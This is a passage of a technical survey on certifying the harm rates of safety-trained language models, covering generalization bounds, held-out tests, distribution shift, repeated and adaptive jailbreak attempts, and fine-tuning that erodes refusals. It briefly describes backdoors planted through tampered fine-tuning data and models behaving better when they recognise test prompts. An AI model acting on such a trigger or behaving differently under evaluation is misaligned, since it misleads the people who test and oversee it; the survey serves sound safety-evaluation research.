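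In prompt optimisation, the developer leaves the model's parameters unchanged and searches for a better instruction. The certificate covers the deployed model with that instruction, and it is stronger if a language model assigns the instruction's wording a higher probability. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* tested this on hate-speech classification with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The best certificate, for the instruction "Is this hate speech?", guaranteed an error rate of at most 46.8% at 90% confidence, while the measured test error was 11.2%. The 46.8% figure omits a factor of 2 from the paper's formula, which gives 61% when the factor is included. However, the sharper formula underlying it gives 37% for the same inputs, so the certificate is still better than guessing.

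*Requential Coding* (2026) uses self-generated training data to obtain much shorter descriptions of whole pretrained language models. For models trained on two billion tokens, both its bounds and the true test loss improve as the models get larger. The bounds cover student models trained by distillation, not the models a developer would normally deploy. They also limit the error in predicting text rather than the harm rate.

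Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify an unmodified model by comparing it with a simpler surrogate. They first bound the surrogate's error rate. They then count how often the two models give different answers on fresh, unlabelled examples, and use the binomial formula to bound the rate of disagreement. The original model's error rate is at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement.

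They used the method on GPT-2 and DistilBERT, two older language models, to classify product reviews. The maximum possible loss was 0.18. GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152, while DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. On the image collections, the tightest bounds came from training a surrogate on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest, so those bounds relied on a held-out test.

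The method is useful when labels are hard to get but unlabelled examples are not. Safety training usually has an automatic judge, so a developer with fresh prompts can run the deployed model on them and judge its responses, which needs no surrogate and gives a tighter result.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, use internal features to bound the loss of the original GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B. They replace each model's activations at one layer with combinations of a limited set of features, bound the loss of this surrogate, and add the measured difference in loss between the surrogate and the original. With 70,000 evaluation sequences, the bound for Gemma-2B was 13.6 bits per token, compared with 18.0 for random guessing and a measured loss of 6.4 for the surrogate. They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality to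 the original model on the same data would give a tighter bound, but defend theirs as an explanation of why the model generalises.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, bound the error of unaltered models by dividing the possible inputs into regions and counting the training examples in each. They tested image classifiers with up to 600 million parameters, trained on 1.2 million images, and report an error bound of 30% for a model with a validation error of 20%. The approach seems to need a lot of data and a good choice of regions. When Bazinet and colleagues applied it to a classifier for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, the bound was 91%, about the error rate of random guessing.

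### When a bound can be tight

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) show in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that part of the looseness of many bounds is unavoidable, even with better proofs. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true risk for every training algorithm and every distribution. They consider overparameterised settings, where the training data are consistent with so many different rules that no algorithm could learn all of them.

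In such a setting, a bound that depends only on the trained model and the training data can't be uniformly tight. One algorithm might always produce the same model, and the correct labels might happen to match that model everywhere, so it makes no errors on the training data or on new data. Another algorithm might produce the same model from the same training data by picking one of many rules that fit, when the correct labels outside that data differ from the model's predictions. The bound has the same inputs in both cases, so it must be large enough for the second, which makes it loose for the first.

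The size of the effect depends on the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. With at most d/2 training examples, any estimate of the risk is wrong by about 1/8 or more for roughly half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution that the theorem considers.

Stability bounds also use information about the algorithm, so this argument doesn't rule them out. Gastpar and colleagues prove a different limit on these bounds. An algorithm that learns well from little data must favour some rules over others. If the training data fit a favoured rule, they may also fit another rule that the algorithm would miss, and no one can tell from the data alone which rule is correct. Gastpar and colleagues study a family of problems with eleven possible labels and show that, when the correct rule is chosen at random, any estimate of such an algorithm's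 risk is wrong by about 0.45 or more at least 40% of the time. An algorithm that learns enough rules of this kind can't have a bound that is tight for every distribution.

These theorems do not show that any particular bound is loose for a particular model, and Gastpar and colleagues stress that other readings of their results are possible. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound name the distributions for which it is tight, or state assumptions about the algorithm that rule out the difficult cases. Compressing the update is another way to avoid those cases. There are at most 2^100 models with 100-bit updates, so their VC dimension d is at most 100, and 10,000 training prompts are far more than d/2. Neither theorem applies to a held-out test, because it uses data that training did not.

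The table compares the methods on the running example, with δ = 0.05. Every row assumes an observed harm rate of 1%, measured on the training prompts or the test prompts depending on the method.

| Method | Data needed | Certified harm rate | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test, 1,000 prompts | 9,000 for training, 1,000 for testing | 1.7% | The deployed model |
| Held-out test, 10,000 prompts | 10,000 for training, 10,000 for testing | 1.2% | The deployed model |
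| Compression, 100-bit update | 10,000 for training | 2.8% | The model with the compressed update |
| Compression, 3,426-bit update | 10,000 for training | 25% | The model with the compressed update |
| Stability, steps of 0.1/t | 10,000 for training | 29% | An average over seeds, if L = 1 and β = 10 |
| Stability, constant steps of 0.001 | 10,000 for training | Vacuous | Nothing |

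## From the training distribution to unseen harmful requests

Every certified harm rate in the table above, including those from held-out tests, is for new prompts from P, the distribution the training prompts were drawn from. But many of the requests that matter most for safety will come from outside P, from people who write in another language, want a kind of help that nobody thought to include, or try to get past the refusals.

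### What the training prompts represent

Safety prompts are rarely a random sample of users' requests. Developers take them from public collections, have language models write them or fill in templates, and then filter them. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) started with 92,840 pairs of responses from two public datasets and kept only the 10,931 in which a judge model labelled the preferred response safe and the rejected one harmful. P is then the distribution of prompts for which someone had recorded a suitable pair of responses, and there is no reason to expect users' requests to follow it.

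The prompts are not independent either. Kumar and colleagues removed training pairs whose prompt also occurred in the validation or test data, but matching prompts in this way need not catch rewordings. To see what rewordings cost, suppose that a test set of n prompts contains m wordings of each request, and that the losses on two wordings of the same request have correlation ρ. The average loss then varies as much as it would with

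effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. The formula comes from adding up variances, since each group of m losses contributes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. For 10,000 prompts in groups of fifty, the effective n is 200 if the wordings always get the same result (ρ = 1). With ρ = 0.1 it is about 1,700, so even a weak resemblance removes five sixths of the sample.

This describes the typical error of a test on a fixed model. A guarantee that assumes nothing about ρ has to use 200.

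Prompts that share a template are related, as are prompts that share a request. If the developer puts 200 requests into the same fifty templates, the 10,000 resulting prompts give fair evidence about new requests in those templates, but the sample size for new templates is only fifty. If none of the fifty produced a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most 5.8% of templates would produce a failure on these requests. This holds only if the fifty were drawn at random from the templates that users will try.

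### Correcting for a different distribution

Let Q be the distribution of requests that the developer wants to cover, and let R_P and R_Q be the harm rates on P and Q. There are two standard ways to relate R_Q to R_P.

One adds the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of prompts. The difference in harm rates is

R_Q − R_P = the sum over prompts z of (Q(z) − P(z)) × f(z) ≤ TV.

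The loss f(z) lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest when the model always fails on the prompts that are more likely under Q and never fails on the others. In that case the sum equals TV.

The other multiplies by the largest density ratio, M. If no prompt is more than M times as likely under Q as under P, then

R_Q = the sum of Q(z) × f(z) ≤ M × the sum of P(z) × f(z) = M × R_P.

Suppose a test has certified a harm rate of 0.3% on P. The harm rate on Q may be as high as 30% if M is 100, or as high as 10.3% if TV is 0.1.

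Neither correction is loose in the worst case. In an earlier example, one request in a thousand was harmful and the model complied with half of those, so the harm rate over all traffic was 0.05%. If Q contains only the harmful requests, M is 1,000 and the bound is 50%, which is the model's actual harm rate on those requests.

M is infinite if Q includes any prompt that P never produces. The developer can avoid this by setting aside the prompts whose ratio exceeds a chosen M and assuming that the model fails on all of them. If 95% of requests from Q have a ratio of at most 10, the limit is 10 × 0.3% + 5% = 8%.

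To use either correction, the developer has to know how far apart P and Q are. Kumar and colleagues measured this for their training prompts and three public benchmarks of harmful requests (AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI). They trained a simple classifier to tell benchmark prompts from training prompts and recorded its AUC, the probability that it scores a random benchmark prompt above a random training prompt. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.503 when they compared two random halves of the training data, and between 0.964 and 0.998 for the benchmarks.

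These figures give a lower limit on the total variation distance. At any threshold, the share of benchmark prompts that the classifier picks out exceeds the share of training prompts by at most TV. This restricts the area that the AUC measures, so

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUC)).

The lower bounds on these distances therefore range from about 0.73 to 0.94. Adding 73 percentage points to any harm rate gives a certificate of at least 73%, which is useless because the model in the running example had a harm rate of 40% before training.

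The density ratio is at least 5.6, because requests about malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the benchmark prompts. If the mix of categories were the only difference, the developer could measure the harm rate in each category and reweight the results, without a worst-case bound. Doing this with the published rates for models trained by standard DPO gives a harm rate of about 22% for the benchmark mix and 19% for the training mix, so the mix has little effect. Most of what the classifier detected must therefore be differences in wording or in finer details of content, for which nobody has a list of density ratios.

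If the developer can collect prompts from Q and judge the model's responses, an ordinary held-out test replaces both corrections, as Zhu and colleagues also prove for their setting.

### How far safety training carries over

Both corrections assume that the model may fail on everything unfamiliar, but real models do much better. Kumar and colleagues started with three models of eight or nine billion parameters whose safeguards had been removed. The models' harm rates on the three benchmarks averaged 85%. Standard DPO on about 7,400 pairs reduced this average to 23.5%, and Kumar and colleagues' method, which presents the examples in three stages of increasing difficulty, reduced it to 9.9%.

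The new method also lowered the harm rate on prompts from categories that were rare in training, from 29.7% to 7.5%. These categories each made up less than 5% of the training prompts but together accounted for 39% of the benchmark prompts.

Performance on P did little to predict these differences. The table shows results for one of the models, Qwen3-8B, under five versions of the training. The middle column is the share of held-out pairs from P for which the model assigns the safe response a higher probability than the harmful one. The last column averages the three benchmarks.

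| Order of the training examples | Prefers the safe response on P | Harm rate on the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random (standard DPO) | 86.1% | 38.1% |
| Easy to hard | 86.3% | 34.5% |
| Random, from a pool that gradually admits harder examples | 86.0% | 18.8% |
| Three stages, random within each | 89.2% | 34.1% |
| Three stages, with a growing pool in each | 88.8% | 13.3% |

A developer who chose the version with the best result on P would have got a harm rate of 34% on the benchmarks instead of 13%. The result on P measured preference for the safe response rather than the rate of harm, so measuring harm on P directly might have been more informative.

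The random seed also mattered more outside P. Over three runs of standard DPO on Qwen3-8B, the standard deviation was 0.2 percentage points for the result on P and 10.3 points for the harm rate on AdvBench. Training that looks very stable on prompts from P can therefore be unstable on other prompts.

The true harm rates may be higher than the reported ones. Two of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand and found that 13 of the 100 the judge had labelled safe were harmful. Some of these responses came from models without safety training, so the error rate for the trained models could be lower. If it were also 13%, a reported harm rate of 9.9% would mean a true rate of about 21%.

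Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested transfer more strictly by leaving whole categories of harm out of the training data. They first trained a version of Mistral 7B only to be helpful, and it gave harmful responses to more than 90% of test requests. They then trained it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. They excluded harassment examples that also involved weapons and illegal-acts examples that also involved misinformation.

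All eight narrowly trained models became much safer, in general and in the category the researchers had removed. Even the worst of them gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original, though it still did so more than a third of the time. Models trained on all categories were safer.

The eight models differed in the ethical principles researchers used to write the target responses. Principles based on virtue ethics gave the safest model when training covered all categories, but consequentialist principles did when it covered only harassment. So here too, the best method on the training distribution was not the best elsewhere.

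Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that the transfer happens because a pretrained model has learned to imitate many characters, and a few hundred examples are enough to bring out a cautious one. In support of this, models trained on consequentialist refusals also agreed more with consequentialist statements about ethics. If they are right, transfer depends on what the model learned in pretraining. A stability bound contains the number of training prompts, the step sizes and the constants L and β, none of which measures what the model learned in pretraining.

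Safety training seems to transfer only partly between languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) looked for directions in models' internal activations that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in widely used languages. After calibration on a few examples from another language, a classifier based on these directions beat one based on random directions in all three models tested. As the title suggests, a model's activations may represent a request in a less common language as harmful even when the model fails to refuse it. A classifier on these activations could catch such requests, but a certificate for the classifier would again cover only the distribution of prompts it was trained on.

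Average results can also hide large differences between kinds of harm. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which studies multilingual safety training with templates, reports attack success rates for seven models by category. For one model, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on requests about harm and misuse and 3.1% on requests about mental harm, although the second figure is based on only 11 types of request.

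Safety training also sometimes clearly fails to transfer. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) changed the form of prompts without changing their meaning. In all four models tested, harmful responses became much more common, while scores on three tests of usefulness changed by at most four percentage points. The models evidently still understood the altered prompts, but their refusals transferred less well than their abilities. The same gap appeared for requests that are harmful only in context, and in conversations with several turns.

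Because each new message in a conversation depends on the model's earlier replies, two models with the same users will receive different distributions of prompts. A valid bound has to treat a whole conversation as one example, so 10,000 messages from 500 conversations count as 500 examples.

Zhu and colleagues use this approach to extend their compression bound to agents, which act over several steps and read the results of their actions. The bound holds if the environment always responds the same way to the same actions, or if its randomness comes from a fixed distribution. It does not cover online tools that change between training and deployment.

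### Users who keep trying

A harm rate describes a single attempt. If each attempt has an independent chance p of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.1% of eliciting a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response in 1,000 attempts is 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires p to be at most about 0.005%. Certifying that with 95% confidence takes at least about 60,000 independent test prompts with no failures.

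How much a user raises the chance of a harmful response by repeating a request depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. Suppose the model always fails on 0.1% of prompts and never on the rest. Someone who repeats one random request 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of success. If every prompt instead carries a 0.1% risk per attempt, that chance rises to 63%. Someone who tries 1,000 different requests from P has a 63% chance in either case. For a given harm rate, an even spread is the worst case for repeated use of a single prompt, because 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens out as p grows.

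Safety training usually makes harmful responses less likely without ruling them out. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) formally assumes that the safety-trained model can still give any response the original model could, with some probability above zero. Under that assumption, someone with unlimited attempts will eventually get a harmful response to any request that the original model could have answered harmfully. The probability may be so small that this never happens in practice, and the developer can limit attempts, for example by suspending accounts after repeated harmful requests.

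### Users who search for failures

A determined user searches for prompts that produce harmful responses instead of drawing prompts at random. Suppose the model always responds harmfully to one prompt in a million from P. These prompts add 0.0001 percentage points to the harm rate, and a test on 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing them all. But a user who finds one can reuse it and share it. For that user, Q contains only the failing prompts and M is a million, so M times the harm rate under P is at least 100%, and the bound gives no protection.

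The user also chooses Q after the developer has finished the model. A test on known attacks gives a valid harm rate for those attacks, but someone may design the next attack specifically to work on this model. A small ε_stab doesn't help either, because it limits only the influence of single training examples.

Kumar and colleagues tried five automated attacks, three of which adapted to the particular model. The attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time against standard DPO and 20.9% against the new method, compared with harm rates of 23.5% and 9.9% on the benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the requests were not the same. For one of the adaptive attacks, the researchers ran only one search per request and note that a larger search could do better, so the harm rate under attack depends partly on how much the attacker searches.

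Test results can mislead in a related way if a model recognises test prompts and behaves better on them, because the results then describe its behaviour on a distribution that users' prompts don't come from.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, developed a statistical theory of attacks on safety-trained models. They divide each prompt into a concept, which is what the user wants to know about, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker can change the query but not the concept. Their theory rests on three main assumptions:

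- The concept alone determines which answers are possible, and the query affects only their probabilities.
- Safety training does not eliminate the harmful answers that the model learned in pretraining.
- The model mostly gives meaningful answers, and does not respond to everything in the same way.

They conclude from these assumptions that no safety training can prevent jailbreaks. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about harmful answers, which is plausible for current training methods because they adjust probabilities, but would not hold for a model that had never learned the harmful information. The result also concerns whether successful attacks exist more than how much effort it takes to find one.

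Su and colleagues also prove a PAC-Bayes bound for pretraining and use a density ratio to apply it to harmful prompts. If a share α of pretraining prompts contains a harmful concept, the average loss on those prompts is at most 1/α times the average loss overall. The loss in this theorem is the distance between the model's answers and the answers found in the world, so a small loss means the model imitates those answers closely. For harmful concepts, a tighter bound is worse for safety, because it guarantees that the model has learned to give the harmful answers too.

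### Fine-tuning after the certificate

A certificate covers one set of parameters, but developers and their customers often fine-tune the model afterwards for other purposes. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on refusals by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on ordinary datasets for tasks such as question answering, mathematics and news classification. Before fine-tuning, the models' harm rates on three benchmarks were between 0.2% and 4.7%. Afterwards, the rates averaged over twelve datasets were between 19% and 31%.

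The harm rate depended heavily on the training dataset. On AdvBench, Llama 3 8B had a harm rate of 0.8% after training on news stories and 85.6% after training on a general instruction dataset. The researchers added a small side network that takes the model's internal activations as input and diverts harmful prompts to a refusal, which reduced the harm rate to below 1% in every case.

Other experiments found smaller effects. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that training on harmless instructions raised Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe responses only from 40.75% to 44.85%. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary harmless data barely changed the safety of three models. But harmless data weakened refusals substantially if it trained a model to answer requests the model would previously have refused. An automated check of that data found nothing harmful,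 so a developer can't rely on screening a fine-tuning dataset for harmful content to keep a certificate valid.

There is a theorem that carries a harm rate over from the old model to the new one. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) proposes a training method in which a guardrail, a separate model that detects harmful text, scores each part of a training response. The model learns from the safe parts and stays close to its earlier behaviour on the others. The theorem says that

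new harm rate ≤ old harm rate + √(2 × KL) + the guardrail's miss rate.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's behaviour has changed. To calculate it, the developer samples responses from the new model and averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is under the new model than under the old. With a KL of 0.01, the square root adds 0.14. One guardrail in the experiments missed 3% of the harmful responses in a test set and another missed 18%, so the total increase would be 0.17 with the first and 0.32 with the second.

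A simpler argument gives a smaller bound. On any one prompt, the two models' probabilities of a harmful response differ by at most the total variation distance between their responses. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2), and the same limit holds after averaging over prompts. For a KL of 0.01, this adds 0.07 to the bound, which no longer includes the guardrail's miss rate.

When harm is rare, the developer can do better still. Write p for the new harm rate and q for the old one. Reducing each response to "harmful" or "harmless" can't increase the divergence, so

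p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL.

If q is 0.3% and KL is 0.01, the largest p that satisfies this is about 1.4%, which would make a useful certificate. But 0.01 is a very small divergence for a whole response, averaging about 0.00003 per token over 300 tokens. If the divergence were 0.01 per token, the total would be 3, and the limit on the new harm rate would be 63%.

The developer also has to estimate the KL from samples. Because the logarithm in the KL has no upper limit, a few rare responses that the samples miss could account for a large share of it. Someone who tampers with the fine-tuning data can also train the model to respond harmfully only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Because the KL and the harm rate are both averages over P, neither will reveal this change if the phrase never occurs in P.

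A developer could also compare the two models' outputs directly, using the disagreement bound of Bazinet and colleagues to transfer a certificate from an old harm classifier to a new one without labels. For models that write text, the developer would have to compare the judge's verdicts on the two models' responses, but the verdicts on the new model are already a held-out test.

The simplest way to renew a certificate on P is therefore to repeat the test on fresh prompts. With 1,000 new prompts and no failures, the limit is again 0.3%, no matter how the model has changed. A company that hosts a thousand customers' versions and wants 95% confidence that all the certificates hold at once has to divide δ by 1,000, which raises the limit for each version to about 1%.
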